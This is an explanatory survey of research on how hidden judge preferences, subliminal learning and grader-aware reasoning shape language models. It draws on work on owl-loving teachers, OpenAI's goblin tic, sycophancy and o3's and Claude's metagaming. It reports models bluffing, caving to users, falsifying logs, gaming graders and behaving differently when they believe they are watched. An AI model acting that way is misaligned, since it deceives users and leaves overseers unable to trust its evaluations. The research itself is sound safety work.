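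The probe still gave a puzzle with a derivable goal a higher score than a puzzle without one in 92–99% of such pairs. But the scores of the underivable puzzles had risen, and at its original cutoff the probe now classified 55–98% of them as derivable. A developer who relied on that cutoff would have missed much of the problem.

The researchers conclude that the models still represented the truth but had stopped reporting it, and so call the behaviour bluffing. The ranking supports the first claim, since a model that had lost the distinction could not produce it, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information when it answers. The probe may also partly track the verdict the model is about to give, because truth and verdict almost always matched when the researchers trained the probe. That would explain why the scores moved towards the new answers.

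## Reward experiments with judges that have hidden preferences

The graders in the bluffing experiments followed fixed rules, but a language model used as a judge also has tendencies that nobody wrote into its instructions. These can affect its scores even on unrelated text. To test whether a model trained on the judge's scores can pick up such a tendency, researchers give the judge a harmless preference, such as liking sloths, and have it score meaningless text. The idea comes from earlier experiments in which one model learned to imitate another's output.

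### Owls in number lists

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything except numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before.

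The effect also occurred with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. In one case, students trained on a misaligned teacher's reasoning gave misaligned answers, although the researchers had kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. Neither language models nor the researchers could reliably find the traits by examining the data. The lists of numbers don't imply anything about owls, unlike the distances to City 50337 in the out-of-context reasoning experiments, which implied that the city was Paris.

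### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student model and its teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about.

A toy network shows how training on one output can change another. Suppose the network has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its "number" output is a + b and its "owl" output is a. Training the teacher to favor owls raises a to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. Training a student to match only that number output raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each. The student's owl output is now 0.5, although it was never trained on that output. In a different network, whose number output is b − a, the same training would lower a, and therefore the owl output, to −0.5. In a large network, the effect of each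 weight depends on the values of all the others, so teacher and student share these accidental links only if they start out nearly the same.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this with a small classifier of handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three auxiliary outputs that mean nothing (*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, 2026). The teacher learns to classify digits, which changes the auxiliary outputs as a side effect. The student then learns to match only the auxiliary outputs, on 60,000 images of random noise. It never sees a digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs (*Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, 2026). It still classifies more than 50% of digits correctly (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026), compared with about 10% for guessing.

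The language models mostly fit this explanation. Number lists from GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not those of Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o affected each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. But the theorem covers only one small training step and doesn't predict how strongly a particular trait will appear.

### Disagreements about the mechanism

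It is less clear how the numbers carry the preference. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, which would give the lists a faint but meaningful clue. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that random noise in the weights should drown out such a clue but add to any accidental links. Hadley and Gultepe added the same noise to teacher and student, and the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma 2B and 1.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. This favours accidental links, though they accept that it doesn't prove these are the only cause.

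Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's activations. They found that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. Reversing the student's shift removed more than half of the learned behaviour. Hadley and Gultepe found this pattern only when they created the teacher's preference with a steering vector. When they used an instruction, as Cloud and colleagues had, the student showed no such vector, and training a single vector on the data failed. The two teams used different models and calculated their vectors differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

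The student also doesn't always learn the teacher's attitude. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers generated by teachers that loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. These students had apparently learned the topic of cats more than a liking for them. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it and 3% if their teacher hated it.

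A student can also pick up traits related to the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that some other trait gained more probability than the teacher's own in 75.3% of their tests. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald".

### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reported that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt. "Wolf" appeared in 50.4% of one Qwen student's answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in 12.9% without one. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning was too fragile to transmit behaviour reliably.

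Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the first result to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank, and it was too low for the smallest adapters. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the effect declined steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. But with 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

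LoRA therefore isn't necessary, although it greatly reduces the data needed. Feng and colleagues suggest that small adapters, penalties on large weight changes and additional data all favour simple solutions, and that "like cats" is a simpler change than memorising thousands of lists. If so, simplicity bias favoured an unintended rule. They reported each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures show what can happen more than what usually happens.

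Most of these experiments concern simple preferences, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect to backdoors, in which a trigger changes the model's behaviour, and to predicting the outputs of a small random network.

### Choosing items from an ordinary dataset

A dataset can have a similar effect even if no biased model wrote any of it. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with ordinary preference data. They measure how much an instruction such as "You really love owls" would increase a model's preference for the chosen answer in each pair:

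score = [log P(chosen | instruction) − log P(rejected | instruction)] − [log P(chosen) − log P(rejected)]

Suppose the instruction raises the log-probability of a chosen answer about household budgets from −40.0 to −39.7 and lowers that of the rejected answer from −42.0 to −42.1. The gap between the two answers grows from 2.0 to 2.4, so the score is 0.4. The researchers keep the pairs with the highest scores and train another model on them without the instruction.

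In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026), OLMo2-7B acted as the judge and selected the top tenth of a standard preference dataset. The researchers then removed any pair that mentioned the judge's preferred animal. Models trained on the remaining selected pairs still mentioned the animal when answering unrelated questions. When the judge was instructed to reply only in a certain language, models trained on its selections used that language, although all the selected text was in English.

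Aden-Ali and colleagues explain this by treating the instruction and each answer as vectors whose inner product approximates the answer's log-probability. Most answers have nothing to do with owls, but their vectors still point slightly towards or away from the owl instruction. These small components add up when a model is trained on thousands of pairs that all lean the same way. Different models have similar vectors, which would explain why the selected data also works on other model families, while most number lists do not.

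The selected pairs keep their original labels, and each may be a reasonable preference. The bias comes from which pairs are in the dataset, so an auditor who reads them one at a time could easily miss it. Some of the bias may still come from the meaning of the text, because removing direct mentions of a subject doesn't remove every hint of it. An automated search can help find the bias, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) recovered prompts describing the hidden trait from data selected this way.

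### A judge that only gives scores

In the remaining experiments, the student writes all of the text and the biased model only evaluates it. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student write five number lists for each prompt. They measured how much more probable each list was under a judge with an animal preference than under a neutral judge. They labelled the list with the largest increase as chosen and the one with the smallest as rejected, then trained the student on these pairs. The student's preference generally moved towards the judge's animal, and away from it when they swapped the labels, but the results were inconsistent across animals.

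That method subtracts the neutral judge's score, which makes the animal preference stand out. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, October 2026) tested a standard version of GRPO, in which the judge's whole score is the reward. The students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 4.27, and the rules excluded the animals' names. Each judge was a copy of the student's original model that had received its animal preference through a system prompt or fine-tuning. Its score was the log-probability it gave to the student's list, so it wrote no text for the student to learn from.

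RL changes a student in many ways unrelated to the judge's animal. To cancel these changes, Kim and Choi trained students in pairs with the same starting weights and prompts, and gave the two judges different animals. They then measured each student's preference margin, which is the log-probability of one animal's name minus that of the other, averaged over 40 questions. Transfer is half the difference between the two students' changes in this margin.

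In eight pairs of Llama students that wrote numbers, for example, the margin of "sloth" over "lemur" fell by an average of 0.59 under the judge that preferred sloths and by 0.77 under the judge that preferred lemurs. Both students had moved towards lemurs, but the sloth judge's student had moved less, so transfer was 0.09 in favour of sloths. A positive result means only that a student ended up closer to its judge's animal than its twin did.

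### From the judge's scores to the student's answers

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages. They ran 48 combinations of student, text type, judge type and animal pair, and excluded two in which the student initially broke the format rules too often.

| Stage | What has to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emission | Judges with different animals score the same lists differently, by more than judges with the same animal do | Clear in 45 of 46 combinations |
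| Absorption | The lists that the judge favours are ones that also move the student towards the judge's animal | Varied in strength and direction |
| Transfer | The difference builds up over 80 training steps | Established in 17, and nearly in one more |
| Behaviour | The student's own answers change | Suggestive in 2 of 12 combinations tested |

The judges' hidden preferences affected their scores through surface features. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with the name of the animal in their system prompt. Each animal also made its judge favour slightly larger or smaller numbers, but this bias was unrelated to the animals' real sizes.

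Absorption is harder to picture. For each list, let d be half the difference between the two judges' advantages, and let k measure how much learning that list strengthens the student's preference for the first animal. In the first training step, transfer is roughly proportional to the sum of d × k over all lists. Suppose the sloth judge favours one list (d = +0.1) and the lemur judge favours another (d = −0.1). If k is 3 for the first list and 1 for the second, the sum is +0.2 and the student moves towards sloths. If the values of k are swapped, the sum is −0.2 and the same scores move the student towards lemurs.

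Absorption measured before training predicted transfer only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.5 across 35 combinations. The combination with the strongest absorption showed almost no transfer. As the student changes, the lists it writes and their links to the animals also change, so a favourable alignment at the start can disappear or reverse.

### How large the transfer was

The 17 established results passed at a 5% false-discovery rate, which should keep the expected share of false positives among them to about one in twenty. All 17 were in the judge's direction, and six came from number lists, which can't contain letters from an animal's name. Under a stricter correction that allows for any dependence between the tests, ten results passed at a 10% threshold.

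A typical transfer of 0.035 means the ratio of the two names' likelihoods differs by a factor of about 1.07 between the paired students. If one student gave the two names equal probability, the other would give them about 51.7% and 48.3%.

To check the cause, Kim and Choi split each reward into the average of the two judges' scores and the part on which the judges differed. When they removed the second part in two of the combinations, transfer disappeared, though the students changed about as much overall as before. The loss of transfer was almost guaranteed, because both students in a pair then had the same reward, but it rules out the measurement itself as the source of the gap. They also replaced the scores with ranks from worst to best, and transfer did not detectably change, so the order of the attempts was apparently enough to transmit the preference.

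"Preference" also probably isn't always the right word for what the judge passes on. Judges told they hated an animal still transferred it in three of six combinations, compared with five for judges told they loved it. When both judges' prompts named both animals and differed only in which one the judge liked, the difference in their scores fell to a fifth or less. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from the animal's name appearing in the judge's prompt. Similarly, Amjith and colleagues' students learned about cats from teachers that hated them.

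The effect also appears to depend on the judge and student being the same model. Transfer was not established in any combination where a Qwen judge scored a Llama student or the reverse, or in any of 16 tests using larger judges with 8 billion parameters, including judges from the student's own family. These judges' preferences did affect their scores, but on different lists. The tests could have missed a weak effect, because they used only eight pairs of students per combination, while every established result had at least 16. But when Kim and Choi pooled all the combinations, transfer was clearly stronger if the judge was the same model as the student.

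### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi then replaced the animals with traits that developers would want to avoid. They told one judge in its prompt that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and told its counterpart that it loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Using 40 pairs for each of 12 combinations, Kim and Choi established transfer in seven combinations at some point in training and in six at the end. In two of those six, the transfer was opposite to the judge's preference, so the student of the rude judge, for instance, moved towards politeness relative to its twin.

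The largest effect came from pairing a harsh judge with Qwen students that wrote invented words. It raised the probability of answers in which the student described itself as harsh. Across all the combinations, the choices implied by the students' probabilities changed by at most about one percentage point, sometimes away from the judge's preference. In the rude–polite combination that went against the judge, the main measure moved towards politeness, but the student's probabilities on forced-choice questions moved towards rudeness.

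Kim and Choi describe these results as undesirable dispositions reaching the student's answers. They showed this for the probabilities of fixed answers about the student's own manner, but did not show that the students wrote ruder or harsher replies. They sampled written answers in 12 of the animal combinations. The share naming the judge's animal rose in two, by less than one percentage point on the same half-difference measure, and neither result was significant after correction for the number of tests. Transfer had not been established in one of those two combinations.

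### What this means for real training

The experiments show that a judge's scores alone can pass information about its prompt or earlier fine-tuning to a student that never sees the judge's words. They give little reason to expect these scores to change behaviour much. The students had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and trained for 80 steps on about 20,000 meaningless lists. Commercial training is much longer, so a small bias might accumulate or other pressures might overwhelm it. Subliminal learning from text grew stronger with more varied data, but this may not hold for a judge's scores.

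The reward was also unusual in reflecting small differences in probability. In practice, judges usually write a grade after reading the answer, and a score from 0 to 9 may hide those differences. However, ordinary answers give a judge far more to react to than random numbers do.

The paired design cancels out the tendencies that the two judges share, which may matter more to developers than the difference it measures. These tendencies moved the students' preferences much more than the difference between the animals did. In the sloth and lemur example, both students moved towards lemurs by several times the gap between them. A developer who looks only for a judge's unusual preferences could miss a larger change that any copy of the same judge would cause.

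Using a judge from a different model family would probably weaken the hidden channel, although that judge could introduce its own preferences. Kim and Choi also suggest screening a judge before training by having it score a sample of the student's text and measuring emission and absorption for a list of unwanted traits. In their 12 tests, this screening identified three combinations that showed no transfer and correctly predicted the initial direction of the other nine. It didn't reliably predict where they would end up, so developers would still need to test the student during and after training. Most of the shifts in these students appeared only in their probabilities, unlike some released models' frequent mentions of goblins, which are visible in their answers.

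## Observations of word habits, flattery and grader reasoning in released models

Developers can trace a released model's odd habits to training data and rewards that outsiders rarely see, and a few have published what they found.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's models came to use goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

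Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed that they were concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose and whose system prompt asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt itself probably explains some of the difference, and the interests of people who choose a nerdy assistant might explain some too.

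To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared attempts at the same task during RL, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and some not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the attempts with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the comparison held the task fixed, the result can't come from some tasks being about fantasy. The reward may not have favoured the words themselves, since it was meant to favour playful answers, and those are more likely to mention goblins. RL would reinforce the words in either case, because it reinforces everything in a high-scoring attempt.

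OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit spread to answers without it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions of goblins rose from 1 in 100 answers to 3 in 100 with the prompt, they might have risen from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 3 in 10,000 without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. That is the most likely explanation, although something else in the training could have raised both rates. A run without the Nerdy reward would test this, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

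The habit could also spread through the data, because developers often reuse a model's outputs as SFT examples. The next model can then pick up a tic without any reward for it. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

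GPT-5.5 provides some of the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often. But GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option, mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did, even with GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers excluded. GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, it had to rely on an instruction in the prompt.

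This grader's preference was easy to see once someone looked, unlike the animal preferences that judges passed on through scores for random numbers. OpenAI still needed several months and at least two investigations to find the grader's preference.

### Flattery and the people who rate answers

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is a more serious habit. A sycophantic model tells people what they want to hear, for instance by giving up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one.

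The usual explanation for flattery is that models learned it from the people who rated their answers. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed human preference data and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Preference training can then teach the model to match users' views.

OpenAI gave a related explanation in spring 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

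Ratings can't fully explain sycophancy, because Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large models already agreed with users' stated opinions before any training on ratings. Later studies traced sycophancy variously to pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) that these studies partly measured different things.

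They tested 13 open checkpoints from five model families, from the base model through SFT and DPO to the released version. Each multiple-choice question appeared once on its own and once after a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". From the model's probabilities for the option letters, they calculated how far its own answer was ahead of the suggested one, and how much of that lead the suggestion removed:

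gap = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to the right answer and 10% to the suggested wrong answer. The gap between their log probabilities is ln 8, about 2.1. A suggestion with a push of 1.5 reduces the gap to 0.6, so the model keeps its answer. If the probabilities had started at 50% and 30%, the gap would have been only 0.5, and the same push would have changed the answer.

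Post-training increased the typical lead of a model's top answer over the next-best option by a factor of about two to twenty. A released model can therefore change its answers less often than its base model while giving the user's suggestion just as much weight. Anyone who counted only changed answers would wrongly conclude that training had made it less sycophantic.

### Two origins

Yao and colleagues found that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining. Every base model already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Across ten such comparisons in each model family on four datasets, the direction was the same before and after post-training in 196 of 200 cases. A good part of the effect isn't deference, though, since just mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

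The pattern is different when a user pushes back during a conversation. In this test, the model answered first and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without giving a reason or naming an alternative. The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers, especially the ones they held firmly. Every post-trained checkpoint gave in more often than its base model at every level of certainty. The released models dropped more than half of their correct answers on the questions where they were least certain, and between 6% and 52% on the fifth of questions where they were most certain.

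Naming an alternative answer had a much larger effect. When "I think the answer is X", with X a wrong answer, came before the question, post-trained models gave X on 12–52% of the questions they had got right. When the same sentence followed their answer, they switched to X on 61–100%. The OLMo-2 checkpoints changed all of their most confident answers. A user's disagreement is some evidence that an answer is wrong, but a model that treated it as evidence should switch less often when it is more confident. Of the released models, only Qwen2.5 Instruct clearly did so, changing about a quarter of its most confident answers.

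The results only partly fit the idea that models learn sycophancy from raters' preferences. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave in most right after SFT, and DPO reduced the tendency. SFT involves no comparisons between answers, so the habit must have come from the example answers or from how the model generalised from them, though human taste may still have shaped those examples. In OLMo-2, the tendency grew from SFT to DPO and again in the released model, which fits the rater-preference explanation better. Yao and colleagues compared complete training recipes, so they can't say which part of the recipe was responsible in either family.

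Researchers also disagree about the conversational result. Yao and colleagues cite Genadi and colleagues, who found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged. The main tests by Yao and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, looked only at a single-letter answer and stopped after one objection. Because these tests were multiple choice, they couldn't measure the gushing praise that people complained about in GPT-4o.

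### Reasoning about graders in o3

A model might learn what raters like without ever representing a rater, but some recent models mention graders in the reasoning they produce before answering.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied when models start metagaming, which they define as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. The term comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge that their character doesn't have. Schoen works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI, which gave them access to checkpoints of its reasoning model o3. In one example, o3 wonders during a coding problem whether hidden tests will run after it submits its solution. In another, it speculates that a language model will grade its reply, although the prompt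 doesn't mention grading.

The checkpoints came from RL meant to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this part of training included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model wasn't calling everything an alignment test. Metagaming, the broader category, rose on both kinds of test.

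Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. Incentives did matter in another test, where the prompt told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would stop its deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation became more common during training in this version, but not in the version where scoring *below* the threshold would stop deployment.

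The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be monitoring or scoring it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya noticed this only after extensive manual review. A search for obvious words like "grader" would have missed some of the increase.

This doesn't mean o3 was becoming malicious. In the test Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined most closely for malice, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended about where it began. They found no sign of the villainous persona that other researchers have produced by training models on bad behaviour. Successful reward hacking remained very rare throughout this stretch of training, so the rise in metagaming doesn't look like a by-product of learning to cheat. They think metagaming is broadly useful for earning reward, which is close to what the selection view of RL predicts.

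It's harder to tell whether the model was thinking about graders more or only writing about them more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) has the same problem in its comparison of four pairs of open models, each pair being a model before and after RL for reasoning. The later models were 32% to 170% more likely to exploit flaws in their instructions or scoring. They also more often mentioned the relevant facts, such as that they could score well without doing the task. But the earlier models might have taken the same facts into account without writing them down. Some of the earlier models also weren't capable enough to get far in the more complicated tasks, which would have lowered their rates of exploiting flaws.

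### When the reasoning disappears

After capability training, OpenAI trained o3 further, including alignment training, before releasing it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the last checkpoint from capability training with the released model.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation to falsify a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
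| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
| High scores block deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In the log test, the model stopped misbehaving and almost stopped mentioning graders. At least two explanations fit this result. The model may have learned to keep honest logs for the intended reasons, and so no longer needed to consider who was checking. Or it may have learned that graders reward honest logs in this kind of scenario, and no longer needed to spell that out. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on ways to tell the two apart.

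A model with the intended motives would behave the same way when it thought nobody was checking, whereas a model following its idea of the grader might not. If developers penalise a model for writing about graders, it may just stop writing about them, which would make the problem harder to see. Schoen and Nitishinskaya therefore want to develop other detection methods while models still write about graders openly.

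Metagaming is rare in ordinary use, at least in writing. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal Codex conversations and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. The two figures come from different models and aren't comparable.

### Looking inside Claude

Anthropic has looked for grader reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, describes a search through tens of thousands of episodes from across the model's RL training. (A system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a new model.) For each episode, Anthropic recorded the model's activations at 50 random tokens and used another network to translate each one into a short English description. A version of Claude then judged whether each description was about a grader or a marking scheme.

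In around 5% of episodes, the activations showed signs of grader awareness although neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. Anthropic also found that the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader in 0.5% of all sampled episodes, but that figure includes episodes where the prompt did mention grading.

Anthropic calls these results preliminary and doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. The true rate could be higher, because a random sample of 50 tokens would miss grader reasoning about 60% of the time if it occupied 1% of an episode's tokens. The rate could also be lower. If one positive description is enough to count an episode, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per description would flag about 5% of episodes by itself. Anthropic says earlier experiments gave it some confidence that the descriptions aren't merely invented. The 5% is also an average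 over training and may not apply to the finished model.

Early in training, Opus 4.8 sometimes wrote openly about graders, mostly in tasks where it operated a computer through its graphical interface. The model was not told in these tasks that it was being graded, though there were hints, such as a bare machine with only one usable application. Anthropic saw no clear cases of such overt reasoning in the final model, which leaves the same ambiguity as in o3's log test.

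A further experiment suggests that beliefs about being tested affect what the model does. Anthropic suppressed directions in the model's activations associated with being tested or watched, then ran it through 200 simulated scenarios. The model became somewhat more deceptive and left out important information more often. The effect is hard to interpret because suppressing unrelated directions had a similar but mostly weaker effect, and the intervention also made the model's output worse overall.

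### Newer Claude models

Before the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic had already included a section on unwritten grader awareness in its card for Claude Mythos Preview. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reported on grader awareness that the model put into words during training. This was more common in coding tasks than in alignment tasks. On matched coding tasks, it was about as common as in Claude Opus 5.

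The same card describes a habit comparable to the goblins. Some computer-use tasks in training had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and the habit generalised to other computer-use tasks. Anthropic audited the whole set and removed the faulty tasks from future runs. Even so, the model successfully cheated in its training tasks at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model, so a model that talks about graders does not necessarily cheat more.

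The latest card, for Mythos 5.2, measures something slightly different: whether the model treats a situation as a test and lets that affect a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found this in 43% of its simulated audits, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether the change was for the better. The complaint is fair, because audits of a model that behaves well only in tests would look too reassuring.

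A little evidence on this comes from outside Anthropic. In an experiment for *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same statement, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The statement may also have served as a hint about what the user wanted.

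### Is this just understanding the task?

Critics of the metagaming research argue that much of the behavior it describes is ordinary comprehension. Any capable reader will ask who wrote a prompt and why, just as a student asks what an examiner means by a question. The model's guess is also often right, since these are tests and there is a grader. On this view, the line between the story of a task and what lies outside it is mainly the researchers' own, and crossing it is hardly a fault in the model.

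Schoen and Nitishinskaya accept much of this. They describe metagaming as useful reasoning that is harmless in itself, and their definition excludes cases where the scenario itself supplies all the information about how the model will be judged. They also admit that by the end of the capability training, o3's reasoning was often too tangled for them to tell whether it believed it was being tested. Their concern is that if a model behaves well because it expects a check, its test results are little evidence of how it will behave when it doesn't expect one.

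Two of Anthropic's examples from early in the training of Opus 4.8 help show where the objection holds and where it doesn't. In one, the model could identify a goal in a web analytics tool by name or by number. It considered which the grader would prefer, noted that both would work, and chose the name because it was easier to read. A considerate person would have done the same, and replacing "grader" with "user" would not change the reasoning.

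In the other, the user wanted a lesson to go live automatically on a certain date, but according to the computer's clock that date had already passed. The natural response is to point this out and ask what to do, but the model speculated that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date and thought about how to satisfy the grader. It focused on an imagined grader instead of the user, who needed to know about the problem. Anthropic finds such cases concerning because they imply that the model, at that stage, prioritized appearing to succeed over succeeding.

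Most published examples fall between these two, and readers can't tell from them how much thinking about a grader contributed to the model's choice. To find out, experimenters have to change what the model believes about the grader while keeping the task the same.

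## Experiments that change a model's beliefs about its grader

When a grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same way as one that tries to do what the developers intend, so good behaviour is no evidence of which one the model is trying to do. Similarly, the human simulator gives the same answers as an honest reporter until the labeller is fooled.

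The model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 through tests designed to provoke reward-seeking. The checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at a grader in 39–42%, so they apparently took some of those actions without mentioning one. A model can also discuss graders at length and then act for some other reason.

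The researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what a model believed about its grader and measured its reward-seeking by how much its behaviour changed.

### Stating the belief in the prompt

The easiest way to change a model's belief is to state the new one in the prompt. The researchers did this with short Python tasks, adding a note that the grader rewards one coding style, such as double quotes, while OpenAI's leadership prefers another, such as single quotes. They then swapped the two preferences. When the prompt also ordered the model to please one party above all, the test correctly identified that party.

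Two ordinary o3 checkpoints, one early and one late, both leaned towards the grader in the test, but neither consistently leaned more. The early checkpoint leaned more when the note was in the system or developer instructions. When the note was in the user's message, the late checkpoint leaned more towards the grader over users (69 points compared with 56), but the two were about level when the rival was OpenAI's leadership (48 and 50). Five other prompt-based tests were just as inconsistent.

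One reason may be that a stated conflict looks like a test. In one transcript, the late checkpoint wrote that the grader decides who passes, but that the real test might be whether it would obey a higher authority even if that lowered its grade. It then used the leadership's quotes. Such clear cases were rare, but metagaming in general became more common over the same training run, which made the model's choices harder to interpret. The late checkpoint was also worse at following ordinary instructions, which would weaken its response to the note for an unrelated reason. Højmark and colleagues accept that these prompt-based results would also fit a model whose reward-seeking hadn't grown, though they think this is less likely.

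The researchers tested a newer model, GPT-5.5, only with prompts. It leaned towards the grader when the note was in the developer instructions. When the note was in the user's message, the model favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons. Adding a one-line label, "subtle_bug", which tends to make models reason about what a task is testing, reversed both results, to −9 and −5 points.

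### Teaching the belief with documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning puts a claim into a model's training data instead of its prompt. Researchers first write a description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model extracts separate facts from the description and expands them into thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The researchers then fine-tune the model under study to predict the text of these documents, as it did with real text in pretraining.

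For example, one invented document is a screencast script in which code with list comprehensions passes 96% of the grader's quality checks. (A list comprehension builds a list in a single expression, while a for-loop adds the items one by one.) Another is a company meeting transcript in which a speaker quotes OpenAI's chief executive as calling double quotes a commitment. Each set has about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens.

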